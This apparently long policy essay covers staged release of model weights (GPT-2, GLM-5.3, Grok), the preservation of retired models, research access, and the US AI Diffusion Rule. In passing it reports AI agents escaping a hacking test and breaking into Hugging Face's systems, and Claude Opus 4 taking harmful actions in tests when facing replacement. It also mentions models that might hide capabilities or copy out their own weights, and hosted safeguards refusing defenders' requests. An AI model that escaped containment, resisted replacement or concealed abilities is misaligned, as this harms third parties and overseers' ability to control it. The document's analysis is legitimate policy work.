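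### What the GPT-2 partners found

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University tested whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of readers in one group found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked out the better samples, as a propagandist might. The groups were fairly small. On July 24, in the first stage of the research, 125 people saw each version of a story about North Korea, according to the methods appendix of *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020).

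Kreps and McCain then repeated the work with a fully automatic process, which was closer to how a spammer would operate. Readers gave the 355-million version a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The last step added only 0.19 points, and OpenAI said this made it more inclined to publish the full model. But OpenAI had itself published the 774-million version three months earlier. The full model scored 0.84 points higher than the 355-million version, which was available before August. Judging each step separately can miss the total increase within one staged release, just as it can across many developers' releases.

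Solaiman and colleagues also reported that some readers noticed inaccuracies or missing sources but still rated a story credible because it sounded plausible. This helps explain why credibility scores differed so little between model sizes. The larger models were more accurate, but accuracy mattered less to readers than plausibility.

Detecting the text automatically was harder than it first appeared. A simple detector could tell the smallest model's text from human writing 88% of the time, but the full model's only 74% of the time. Guessing would have scored 50%. OpenAI later adapted another language model into a detector that was about 95% accurate on the full model's text. The company thought this was too low for automatic use and estimated that a working system might need 99.9% to 99.99%.

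People wrote most of the text online. Suppose a website receives a million posts and 10,000 of them are machine-written. A detector that is right 95% of the time about both kinds would catch 9,500 of the machine-written posts, but it would also flag 49,500 posts by real people. About 84% of the posts it flagged would be by real people. At 99.9% accuracy, it would catch 9,990 machine-written posts and wrongly flag 990 of the posts by real people.

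Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing (white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist), and it produced propaganda that fitted each ideology. Fine-tuning also made the text much harder for an existing detector to recognise as machine-written. The detector almost never flagged human writing, though, so even if it flagged only 1% or 2% of an account's posts, an investigator would have good reason to suspect that a machine was writing them.

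OpenAI meanwhile watched public forums for misuse. It found people discussing spam and phishing but no sign that anyone had written code to do either, and the discussion had faded by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues thought media coverage of the February announcement had prompted much of it. They also warned that governments and skilled criminal groups would be much harder to observe, so OpenAI learned mainly about amateurs.

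In August, OpenAI said it planned to release the full model within a few months unless a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version changed its mind. By November, other organisations had released larger language models, so withholding the full GPT-2 offered much less protection than it had in February. OpenAI still kept to its schedule, partly to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

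### Replicas and critics

By then, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, had rebuilt and published the full GPT-2 model. They had no previous experience with language models. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues estimated that training the model from scratch would cost about $50,000 in rented computing. They modified code from Grover, a similar model built to study fake news, and collected their own web pages because OpenAI hadn't released its data. Their model predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most of the datasets they tried.

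Another student, Connor Leahy at the Technical University of Munich, trained a model of the same size and at first intended to publish it, but decided not to after discussions with other researchers. In *Addendum*, he acknowledged that his model was weaker than OpenAI's, but thought releasing it could still have some effect and would undermine the message he wanted to send. Withholding GPT-2 had therefore influenced at least one person who could have released a replica, but it took only one other team to make one public. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups with replicas.

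Cohen argued that keeping the model closed slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large language models were the best tools for detecting their own output. OpenAI's experiments partly support him. A detector trained on text from the larger versions worked well on the smaller ones, but one trained on the smaller versions did worse on the larger ones, so defenders needed text from the model OpenAI was holding back.

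OpenAI had met some of this need in May by publishing about 250,000 text samples for each size and setting, including samples from the full model. A defender could train a detector on these without having the weights. But the samples couldn't include text from versions that an attacker had fine-tuned. When OpenAI fine-tuned a model on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of one of its early detection methods fell to 76%. Defenders would have needed the model itself to prepare for this, so the samples only partly substituted for the weights.

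Other researchers were less critical. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that the staged release did little in this case because the work was so easy to copy, but that it might set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni, whose Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence had staged the release of Grover, praised OpenAI's intention but questioned the publicity. OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, replied that the field would need many precedents for handling high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one.

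The lack of visible misuse doesn't show that the delay worked. If the delay had been preventing a surge in fake news, the surge should have started once the Brown replica was available in August, but OpenAI still saw no strong evidence of misuse in November. GPT-2 was probably less useful to spammers than OpenAI had feared, partly because somebody still had to check its output. The delay's clearest benefits were the partner studies, the detector and a set of contracts that other developers could reuse.

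Clark later became more cautious about acting on predicted harms. In a 2024 essay quoted by Willison (2024), he looked back on the GPT-2 warnings and described the danger of using imagined future risks to justify policy today. He still supported the original recommendation that governments monitor AI's effects. But he called policy a ratchet, because governments rarely give back powers they have taken. If he is right, a government that restricts a model should include in the rule the conditions for lifting the restriction, since it may otherwise never loosen it.

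### The Stable Diffusion leak

Stability AI also planned to publish Stable Diffusion's weights after a period of hosted access, but the 2022 leak ended that period after 12 days, leaving little time for research. Solaiman found no standard length for the stages of a release, but noted that serious study of a model's effects on society generally takes several weeks, often months and sometimes years.

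A developer that plans to learn from outside testers has to give them some kind of access, and each tester who receives the weights could leak them. Solaiman and colleagues had recognised this problem during the GPT-2 release. If each of n partners independently has a chance p of leaking the model, then:

Chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each partner has a 2% chance of leaking the model, the chance of at least one leak is about 8% with four partners and about 64% with fifty. The 2% is only an example, and partners with good security should do better than careless ones. But the risk grows with each partner who has a copy, so a developer can probably involve many more people if they work on its servers and never receive the file. Someone could still steal a hosted model from the developer, but that would take an intrusion or a dishonest employee.

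A model can leak at any point, so a developer can't safely leave its most important precautions until the end of the waiting period. Even the first version it gives to testers should be one whose leak it could tolerate. Otherwise, testers should have access only through the developer's own machines.

### GLM-5.3 in August 2026

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026. Subscribers to its coding service could use the model that day, and the company promised to publish the weights within two weeks, according to DoNews' report on *GLM-5.3*. The model was better at hacking than Z.ai had expected. Z.ai planned to spend the two weeks evaluating the model's safety and making it less useful to attackers while keeping it useful to defenders.

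Z.ai withheld GLM-5.3's most sensitive features for building attacks from subscribers and limited them to vetted security partners, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). The company also screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained it to refuse malicious tasks, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

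Once people could download the model, the only safeguard left would be its refusal training, and they could remove that too. According to Axios, Z.ai acknowledged at launch that it couldn't control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public. Z.ai could therefore use the two weeks of hosted access to test how customers behaved under its supervision, but it could learn much less about what would happen without it.

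Z.ai published the weights of *GLM-5.3* on August 28. IT Home's report from August 29 dates the company's announcement to the previous evening, and KIberblick's article also gives August 28. Noze's review gives August 25, but Noze consulted the download page on September 2 and may have mistaken the date Z.ai created the page for the date the files became public. The August 28 date is better supported, and it makes the delay exactly the two weeks that Z.ai had announced.

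The effect of the extra work is unclear. Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3* gives the same hacking scores as the August 14 announcement, including 54.4 on ExploitBench, so they provide no evidence that Z.ai made the published version worse at hacking. The company may have strengthened the refusals instead. It would have been much more informative if the vetted partners had tested the final weights before and after deliberate fine-tuning.

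Two weeks also gave defenders very little time. On the day of the launch, Z.ai opened a public register of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, and offered to scan maintainers' code with a GLM model if they wanted help. But the maintainers who received Anthropic's reports through Project Glasswing had marked only a small fraction as fixed after seven months, and nothing suggests that they could have worked through another large batch in two weeks.

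The licence does little to prevent misuse either. It closely follows the permissive MIT licence and allows people to run, modify and sell the model. The security review described earlier applies only to very large companies that host the model for others, and Z.ai decides what it covers. Noze's review of *GLM-5.3* adds that the licence exempts products that build the model into a specific feature and services that only pass requests to somebody else's copy.

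While Z.ai was still holding back GLM-5.3, it released the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, under the ordinary MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. By September 2, people had downloaded Flash 441,348 times and the larger model 94,403 times. Withdrawing the larger model's original file at that point would have achieved very little, because outsiders had already made several compressed versions of it, and one set of these had 74,544 downloads.

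### Reactions to the GLM-5.3 delay

Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the safety organisation Concordia AI, said that to his knowledge no Chinese developer had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of a model's weights. According to ChinaTechNews, he saw the delay as a sign that Chinese companies were getting better at managing the risks of open-weight models. Concordia and Z.ai had co-written a framework for managing those risks, so Concordia had some stake in Z.ai's reputation. Still, the delay set a precedent that other Chinese developers can now be asked to follow.

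OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded on August 17, while the weights were still closed. He linked to the GLM-5.3 announcement and warned that open-weight models with hacking skills close to the best available would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells competing models. A few weeks earlier, some of its AI agents had escaped from a hacking test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which distributes most open-weight models.

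Hugging Face's response to that break-in gave supporters of open models a good example. Its staff wanted to use AI to investigate, but safeguards on leading American models blocked their requests. The company used GLM-5.2 instead, Axios reported. Defenders can use a downloaded model without anyone's permission, whereas a hosted model with cautious safeguards can refuse to help when they most need it.

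The dispute continued after the release. In October, Anthropic published a report describing GLM-5.3 as a serious cyberattack risk, largely because anyone can download and alter it. Newsroom America (2026), a news site, contrasts the caution of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, with the position of Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who wants the United States to develop more open models. Both have commercial interests in the outcome, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells the chips that run open ones. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute said the clearest argument for open models is that they keep power from concentrating in a few companies. That argument doesn't depend on GLM-5.3 being harmless, and a two-week delay barely weakens it.

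### xAI's older models

xAI has come closest to making replacement the trigger for publication. It released the weights of Grok-1 on March 17, 2024, about four months after launching the Grok chatbot. Grok-1 had 314 billion parameters and came under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The published version was the base model, without the later training that made Grok useful in conversation. xAI announced its successor, Grok-1.5, less than two weeks afterwards, so the company opened Grok-1 slightly before replacing it.

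When xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025, Musk described a more general rule, under which the company would open each version once the next one was fully out. He expected Grok 3 to be stable enough for Grok 2 to be opened within a few months. xAI published Grok 2.5, which Musk called its best model of 2024, on August 23, 2025, about six months after launching Grok 3 and six weeks after launching Grok 4.

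| Model | Launch | Successor | Publication of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | November 2023 | March 2024 | March 2024 |
| Grok 2 and 2.5 | August 2024 | February 2025 | August 2025 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | July 2025 | Promised for about February 2026 |

The terms had become stricter by Grok 2.5, whose licence allows commercial use but forbids using the model or its output to train other large AI models. This restriction protects xAI from competitors and has almost no effect on misuse. It also prohibits distillation, one of the main ways an old model could help smaller developers, although xAI would struggle to catch an anonymous user who did it anyway.

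By August 2025, stronger open-weight models were available from DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI, so Grok 2.5 probably gave misusers little new capability. But xAI's rule would have led it to publish Grok 2.5 even if the model had been far ahead of those alternatives. Grok 3 gave xAI a better product to sell but didn't change what the public could already download, which determines the marginal risk of publishing the older model.

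When he announced Grok 2.5, Musk said that xAI would open Grok 3 in about six months, which would have been around February 2026, a year after Grok 3's launch. It isn't clear that xAI had published the weights by December 2026. A rule based on replacement also needs precise terms. In Musk's promise, "fully out" could mean the day a successor launches, the day it leaves testing or the day most customers have moved to it, and a company can postpone the last two without openly breaking its word.

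### Why closed developers publish new models instead

After GPT-2, OpenAI didn't publish the weights of another language model for nearly six years. In August 2025, it released gpt-oss, which it had built to be open, and kept GPT-4 and GPT-4o closed. Solaiman traces the wider pattern back to GPT-2. From 2019 to 2022, language models with fewer than six billion parameters were more often open, while large companies tended to keep their most powerful ones closed.

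Developers keep parts of their systems closed to protect themselves from competition, guard intellectual property and prevent misuse. Concerns about privacy and consent can also stop them from releasing training data. A model built for open release avoids several of these problems because its developer can choose the training data with publication in mind, leave out hazardous or legally risky material, and use a design that competitors already know. A developer that releases an old flagship model has to accept choices it made for a service it expected to control.

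A new model can also be closely related to fewer of the developer's current products, which reduces the risk that attackers will use its public weights to find attacks that work on the hosted models. The benefit is smaller if the developer trains the new model on a current product's output, because the two may then share some weaknesses.

New models are also better suited to practical use. Companies design flagships to run on large clusters with their own software, so the developer would have to pay engineers to adapt an old model to standard equipment and write instructions for something it no longer sells. People also seem to prefer smaller models, judging by the downloads of GLM-5.3 Flash, although its simpler licence may have helped. For the same effort, a company can offer a newer model that is more capable and cheaper to run.

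If the decision to publish a model's weights depended only on marginal misuse risk, many developers would have a stronger case for publishing their old models than their new ones. A developer usually wants a new open-weight model to be among the best available, so the model is likely to add some capability beyond what is already public. In OpenAI's tests, fine-tuned gpt-oss did slightly better than existing open-weight models on some biology tasks. A retired flagship that has fallen well behind the best open-weight models would probably add less.

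Publishing a purpose-built model also does little for people who need a particular older model, though it serves those who need any good model they can run themselves. A researcher who wants to know why GPT-4o flattered its users, for example, can't find out by studying gpt-oss.

### Restricted hacking models

Widening hosted access should be an easier step than publishing weights, because the developer can reverse it. For example, people could at first use OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 only through the company's own interface. Seven months later, Solaiman notes, OpenAI let other businesses build it into their software through an API.

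Access to the most capable hacking models has widened less steadily. Anthropic first gave its Mythos model to about 50 organisations in April 2026 and later added more partners. In June, the US government limited access to two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to American citizens. Anthropic then suspended access to Fable 5, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 a day after the government acted, and the model's open licence made it more attractive to customers who had just lost access to an American model.

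The restriction on Fable didn't last in that form, and by December Claude Fable 5.2 was the strongest closed model the public could use. But this gave the public access to a newer model, with whatever safeguards Anthropic had added, and didn't settle what should happen to the original Mythos.

In August, OpenAI and Anthropic still required organisations to register for their most capable hacking models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this "permanent approach" with Z.ai's temporary delay. It isn't clear that either company has since opened one of these restricted models to ordinary customers, or said what would lead it to do so.

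GLM-5.3 gives both companies a reason to reconsider the restrictions on their older models. Anthropic's researchers thought it had made abilities like Mythos Preview's public within about five months. An attacker who can download such abilities has less reason to get them from a monitored service by deception. But a small software company may be unable to register for access, or may not know that it can. The developer could start by giving every verified business access to the older model, then watch for abuse and narrow access again if necessary.

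There is still a case for keeping the registration rule. Claude Mythos 5 scored higher than GLM-5.3 on tests of how well models build attacks. A hosted model is also much easier to use than a 753-billion-parameter download, which matters for less skilled attackers. These differences don't require a permanent restriction, but they suggest that the company should compare the models on complete attacks, using attackers of different skill levels, before it relaxes the rule.

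### Which delays had a test

| Case | Time before weights became public | What opened the model | Was there a stated test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version | Nine months | OpenAI's judgement after studies by partners | Partly: new findings or misuse could stop it |
| Stable Diffusion | 12 days | A leak | None took effect |
| GLM-5.3 | Two weeks | An announced date, after a safety evaluation | An evaluation, but no public pass mark |
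| Grok 2.5 | About a year | The launch of a successor, then a further wait | No |
| Grok 3 | Promised after about a year | An approximate date | No |

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 came closest to a real test, because OpenAI named evidence that could change its plan and considered outside evidence. Yet no partner could know in advance how bad a finding had to be to change the plan. OpenAI went ahead even though the Middlebury researchers showed that extremists could adapt the model and the detection studies found lower accuracy than OpenAI wanted. That may have been the right decision, given the replicas and the lack of misuse. But if a rule allows a release after both good and bad results, outsiders have little basis for predicting the next one.

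The studies might also have led to a different decision if the model had been more dangerous. OpenAI had nine months to publish a smaller version, observe it and design further tests. Z.ai had only 14 days and had announced the date before it finished its evaluation. If the evaluation had gone badly, Z.ai would have had to disappoint customers expecting the weights. Withholding them would have been easier if Z.ai had announced the pass mark first, and the date only after the model had met it.

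## Keeping retired models available without publishing their weights

A developer that isn't sure whether an old model is safe to publish can store the weights and decide later. It can still put the model back on its servers, share it with a few researchers or publish it. Deleting the weights rules out all three. Storage is also cheap. At two bytes per weight, a model with 2.8 trillion weights takes up 5.6 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive.

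Plans for using stored models are often vague. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 from ChatGPT in 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to keep the weights "on a special hard drive" for future historians, according to the Indian news site LatestLY. He didn't say when historians would get them or on what terms.

### Anthropic's promise to keep weights

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), published on November 4, go further. Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every model it has released to the public, and of any model it puts to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. In January 2026, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and values Anthropic wants its models to have, added an exception for "extreme cases", such as a legal order to delete the weights. It also says Anthropic will try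 to preserve the weights even if the company closes.

Anthropic gives four reasons for the commitments:

- Some models have behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement. In fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 usually argued for its survival by ethical means, but took harmful actions when the test left it no other option.
- Some users value a particular model's character even when newer models are more capable.
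- Researchers still have a lot to learn from past models, especially by comparing them with current ones.
- Models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally. Anthropic calls this the most speculative reason.

None of these reasons concerns misuse. The commitments leave Anthropic the option of publishing a stored model later, but it sets no condition under which it would do so.

Anthropic also promised to interview each model about its development and use when deprecating it, and to record any preferences the model has about future models. Anthropic will store the transcripts with the weights but doesn't promise to act on the preferences. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement. It asked for a standard interview process and more help for users attached to a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published a trial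 support page for those users.

According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, some people who talk to these models a lot doubted the neutral answers. They reported much stronger reactions from Sonnet 3.6 in their own conversations and wanted outsiders to conduct some of the interviews. Mowshowitz supports a wider range of interviews but doubts that either group has found the model's "real" preferences, because a model's answers depend heavily on the setting. Anthropic also acknowledges this problem.

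### Claude Opus 3 after retirement

Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on January 5, 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. In February, Anthropic announced in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that all paying subscribers could still use the model on claude.ai. Developers and researchers could apply for API access, and Anthropic said it would approve requests liberally. It chose Opus 3 because many users loved the model and researchers found it unusually interesting.

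Opus 3 had also expressed interest in sharing its "musings" outside conversations with users, so Anthropic gave it a newsletter. The company planned to post an essay each week for at least three months. Staff would review the essays but not edit them.

Anthropic made no similar promise for other models. By December 2026 it had retired seven more from its API, including Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.1 lasted exactly one year. Anthropic's list of retirements doesn't mention continued access to any of the seven, but it also omits the special arrangement for Opus 3, so it is weak evidence about what researchers can obtain by asking. It is also unclear whether paying subscribers could still use Opus 3 in December.

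Researchers may sometimes still be able to use a Claude model after Anthropic retires it, because Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they offer on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud. This may extend access by a few months, but researchers would still need a long-term arrangement.

### OpenAI's Codex model

OpenAI had improvised an arrangement for researchers three years earlier with Codex, a programming model. In March 2023, it gave three days' notice that it would end support for Codex. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* counted 96 computer-science papers that mentioned Codex in their abstracts, and called that an underestimate. OpenAI recommended GPT-3.5 as a replacement. But if GPT-3.5 gave a different result from the one in a paper, researchers couldn't tell whether the paper was wrong or the two models differed.

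After complaints, OpenAI promised to keep supporting Codex for researchers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead*. Researchers had to apply through a form, and AI Snake Oil criticised OpenAI for not explaining who qualified or how long approval would take. OpenAI offered the access for an unspecified "limited period of time".

OpenAI kept a version of Codex running for researchers for a while after the public shutdown. OpenAI's *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023) records a 15-minute failure of that version on June 2, ten weeks after the shutdown. It isn't clear how many researchers were using it or when their access ended. A researcher planning a two-year study would have needed to know the end date before starting.

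OpenAI now gives much longer notice before retiring a model, but its deprecation policy still includes no research programme for retired models and no promise to keep their weights. It may sell dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but that probably suits a large business better than a university laboratory. Mowshowitz wrote in November 2025 that he had seen no other AI company go as far as Anthropic. It isn't clear that Google has made a comparable promise since then. Anyone can keep a copy of the Grok models xAI has published, so their preservation doesn't depend on such a promise.

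### What research needs old models

The most basic use of an old model is to repeat a published experiment. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli et al., 2026) examined 74,029 papers on language technology published since 2018. Of these, 20,575 used at least one closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Among those 20,575 papers, 71.6% used at least one model version that the companies had deprecated by June 2026, and 34.3% used at least one that they had shut down. For 1,348 papers, none of the closed models they used from these companies was still available.

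Medical research has a similar problem. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) found 8,931 mentions of the 50 most popular models in paper abstracts. In 42% of them, the model had been retired by the time the paper came out or was due to be retired within two years. A third of the 172 papers that used Claude Sonnet 3.5 were published after it was retired.

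The 42% figure is now too low. 1,302 of the papers used GPT-4o, which had no retirement date when Wolfrath and colleagues collected the dates in July 2026. OpenAI has since announced that it will remove the model from the API in January 2027, so any of those papers published in the two years before that date should also count toward the figure.

Keeping the models available would make only some of these studies reproducible. Dong and colleagues found that only 14% of the closed-model mentions they examined gave the exact version. They also cite a review in which the reviewers could not fully reproduce any of 85 studies built on OpenAI models, and retired models were only one of the causes. Dong and colleagues recommend that authors save a model's raw outputs, name an open-weight substitute and report its results, or acknowledge that nobody will be able to repeat the experiment exactly.

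Other researchers can use saved outputs to check the original analysis, but not to answer new questions. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) describes a study whose raw outputs had survived, but ten of its fifteen models had disappeared from the hosting provider by August 17, about two months after the tests. The researchers wanted to know whether some models had failed during the original tests because of the models themselves, the provider, a time limit or their own software, but they could no longer run the same models to find out.

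Other research compares several generations of models. If someone invents a better test for flattery in 2027, they would need to run it on models from 2022 onwards to learn when the problem began and which changes in training made it worse. Vale.Rocks' *AI Model History is Being Lost* notes that the model behind ChatGPT's launch in 2022 is already unavailable to the public. The essay adds that retirement makes companies less accountable, since outsiders can't check claims about a model they can't run.

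To let researchers reproduce a retired model's behaviour, a developer would have to preserve more than the weights. The software that runs a model, its hidden instructions and the filters around it can all change its answers. A researcher who had GPT-4o's weights but not ChatGPT's instructions from April 2025 might not see the behaviour that users saw that month.

### The cost of keeping old models running

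Storing a model costs little, but keeping it ready to answer questions is expensive. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in line with their number. Mowshowitz divides the cost into two parts. Engineers have to keep each model working as the company's other systems change, and the company has to either keep a copy loaded on its chips or start one whenever somebody asks, which is slow. For N models:

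Yearly cost = N × (maintenance per model + computing per model)

The total cost keeps rising because the number of retired models does. Suppose a company retires seven models a year, roughly Anthropic's recent pace, and keeping each one available costs $1 million a year. The company would pay $7 million in the first year, $35 million in the fifth, and $105 million over all five years. The $1 million is invented, and Mowshowitz says he doesn't know the real cost even roughly. But the example shows why a company might agree to keep one favourite model and refuse to promise the same for all of them.

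Slower or less frequent access would be cheaper. If computing made up $800,000 of each model's yearly cost, running each model for only one week in four would cut the computing cost to $200,000. With maintenance still at $200,000, the five-year total would fall from $105 million to $42 million. This schedule could suit researchers, who can prepare their questions and run them all in the same week, but it would be much less suitable for someone who talks to an old model every evening.

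Users could also pay for access. Vale.Rocks discusses a 2024 proposal by Johnson and Obradovich under which companies would restart old models on request and charge the people who asked. Johnson and Obradovich also suggested a shared public or outside host, which could run many companies' models more cheaply. Vale.Rocks sees little reason for companies to offer paid access, and worries that it would exclude people who couldn't afford it and let a company turn away journalists who criticize it. Vale.Rocks also doubts there would be enough demand to pay for a shared host.

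### Access suited to researchers

Different studies need different levels of access, and most don't need a copy of the weights.

| Type of access | What researchers could do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access on request | Repeat experiments and run new tests | The developer chooses who gets access and can end it |
| Access to internal activations | Study how the model produces a behaviour | The developer has to maintain extra tools, and may reveal design secrets |
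| Fine-tuning on the developer's servers | Test how further training changes the model | Someone could make a dangerous version |
| Weights held by a trusted third party | Any of the above, if the third party has the tools | Thieves have another copy to target |

Someone studying GPT-4o's flattery, for example, could use ordinary hosted access to measure how often the model agrees with false statements. With access to its activations, the intermediate values that white-box testers see, they could look for internal patterns that are present when it agrees but not when it corrects the user. With fine-tuning access, they could test whether training on a few hundred examples of honest disagreement fixes the problem or only hides it.

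Letting outsiders fine-tune a model could also help its developer decide whether to publish it, because they could measure its headroom before the developer released the weights. The developer would have to keep the fine-tuned versions on its own servers and delete or restrict any dangerous ones. OpenAI currently shuts down customers' fine-tuned versions along with the model they came from, which ends any study of them.

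A model's age may justify loosening its filters for approved researchers. Dong and colleagues note that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse can also block legitimate scientists, and that mostly large companies have access to unfiltered models. If the public can already download a model that is equally capable in those fields, giving a vetted laboratory an unfiltered older model should add little danger. The laboratory could also compare the older model with the current one without either model's filters affecting the results.

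A third-party custodian would be most useful if the developer lost interest or went out of business. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic arrange for someone else to take over its weights if it closes and hold them until they are safe to publish. A university group or government institute might also decide more fairly than the developer which critics get access. But the agreement would have to settle who pays, who approves requests and who may delete the weights. If the custodian only stored the file and had no money to run the model, researchers would gain very little.

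### When a developer might need to delete a model

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *On model weight preservation*, accepts that old models are valuable for research, but argues that Anthropic shouldn't have promised to keep them all. He imagines a company discovering, after release, that a model is extremely good at designing biological weapons or improving itself. Tests before release could easily miss this, partly because a capable model might hide what it can do. The company should be able to delete the model quickly. If it keeps the weights, an outsider might steal them, or the model or another AI might copy them out.

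A company can shut a model down without deleting it. A reader of Häggström's essay suggested moving the weights to a high-security facility with no network connection, where safety researchers could study the dangerous ability until a set date for permanent deletion. They might learn how to spot the same ability in later models. The move would make theft much harder, but a dishonest employee would still be a risk.

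The danger of theft also depends on how long the model stays ahead of what the public can download. Suppose thieves have a 1% chance each year of getting the weights. If open-weight models match the dangerous ability after one year, the chance of a theft before then is 1%. If they take five years, it is about 5%. This is a good argument for keeping the weights of most old models, because a thief would soon gain little from them. The argument doesn't hold for a model that could start a pandemic, where even a 1% chance may be too high and nobody should count on open-weight models catching up.

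Meditations on Digital Minds' *Model weight preservation* largely agrees with Häggström and recommends safety exceptions to any promise to preserve weights. The post considers the argument that an unbreakable promise would make future AI systems more willing to cooperate, but doubts that anyone would believe such a promise. Anthropic's exception for "extreme cases" might already cover a dangerous model, but the company's only example is a legal requirement. Anthropic could clarify whether severe danger counts and who would decide.

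### Whether storage does anything for the model

Häggström takes the possibility of AI welfare seriously, but he rejects preventing bad behaviour as a reason to preserve weights. He argues that if people have to adopt a policy to avoid provoking a dangerous AI, they shouldn't have built that AI. Mowshowitz had already given a broader reason to preserve weights: future models will learn how companies treated earlier ones, whether or not anyone intends them to, and a record of cooperation is worth having.

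Preserving a model's weights may not reassure the model. *Model weight preservation* compares it to keeping a dead person's DNA and later using it to create people who live happy lives, none of whom would be the person who died. Weights contain much more of a model's psychology than DNA does of a person's, but according to the post, this makes little difference, since someone who dies doesn't survive just because an exact double lives in a distant galaxy. If any being in an AI system has interests, it might be one running copy or a single conversation. Storing the weights would preserve neither, and keeping every machine that had run the model would be far too expensive.

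The post still supports preservation, mainly as a precedent. Preserving weights is one of the few things an AI company has done partly for a model's sake, and it encourages companies to avoid irreversible actions while they don't know what matters. It also lets a company do more later if the evidence for AI welfare gets stronger. The programmer Simon Willison, quoted by Mowshowitz, finds the welfare argument bizarre but fully supports archiving the weights. The research value alone probably justifies the small cost of storage.

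Welfare matters more to the choice between hosting an old model and publishing its weights. Some people responded to Anthropic's announcement by asking it to publish the weights. Janus, a pseudonymous writer who has studied Opus 3 closely, replied that people wouldn't want their own brains made public. According to Janus, Opus 3 worries about corrupted copies of itself, prefers trustworthy custodians, and would accept publication only if there were no other good option. Anthropic has let some Claude models end conversations with abusive users on claude.ai, but anyone running a downloaded copy could leave that feature out.

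## Rules whose limits rise with what is already public

A stored model stays closed until somebody decides to open it, and a company or government agency may never make that decision. A rule can avoid this problem if its limit rises automatically as stronger models become public. The United States included such a limit in the AI Diffusion Rule, which it added to its export regulations in January 2025.

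### What the AI Diffusion Rule controlled

The rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports of sensitive technology. It covered advanced chips and, for the first time, the weights of AI models. A company needed a licence to send a closed model's weights abroad if training the model had taken 10²⁶ or more operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as a multiplication). The Bureau would normally refuse a licence unless the company was based in the United States or one of 18 partner countries.

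For a simple model that uses all its weights every time, the rule's technical notes count operations like this:

Training operations = 6 × number of weights × pieces of training data

Training a model with 500 billion weights on 30 trillion fragments of words would take 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the limit. Training it on 40 trillion fragments would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ and need a licence. A developer couldn't avoid the limit by training a small model on a large closed model's output. If more than 10% of the operations used unpublished data from one closed model, the developer had to add the operations used to train that model to its own total.

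The rule didn't restrict hosted access or the publication of weights. A company that needed a licence to store a model in a foreign data centre could have published the same weights worldwide without one. The conditions for approved data centres, included in AGORA's unofficial copy of the rule, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), expressly leave companies free to publish weights deliberately. The Bureau thought the benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks for the time being, and knew of none trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

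### The floating limit

The Bureau also exempted closed models that had fallen behind open ones. It used the marginal-risk argument, reasoning that a hostile group would have "no incentive to divert" a closed model's weights if it could download a more powerful model.

The exemption itself is more complicated than the reasoning behind it. It depended on how many operations somebody would need to build a model as capable as the best published one, "based on the most efficient 'published' methods". A closed model that had taken fewer was exempt. Capability meant performance on "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks". If N is the number of operations needed, then:

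Licence limit = the larger of 10²⁶ and N

The best published model's own training total does not set N. *The Parting Blow*, a guide to the rule by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, omits the part about efficient methods but describes the effect well in saying that the limit can "float upwards".

Suppose a foreign company publishes a model trained with 4 × 10²⁶ operations. With the most efficient published methods, someone could match its benchmark scores using 3 × 10²⁶, so N is 3 × 10²⁶. An American company has two closed models, A and B.

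| Closed model | Training operations | Before the foreign release | After the foreign release |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 × 10²⁶ | Needs a licence | Exempt |
| B | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | Needs a licence | Needs a licence |

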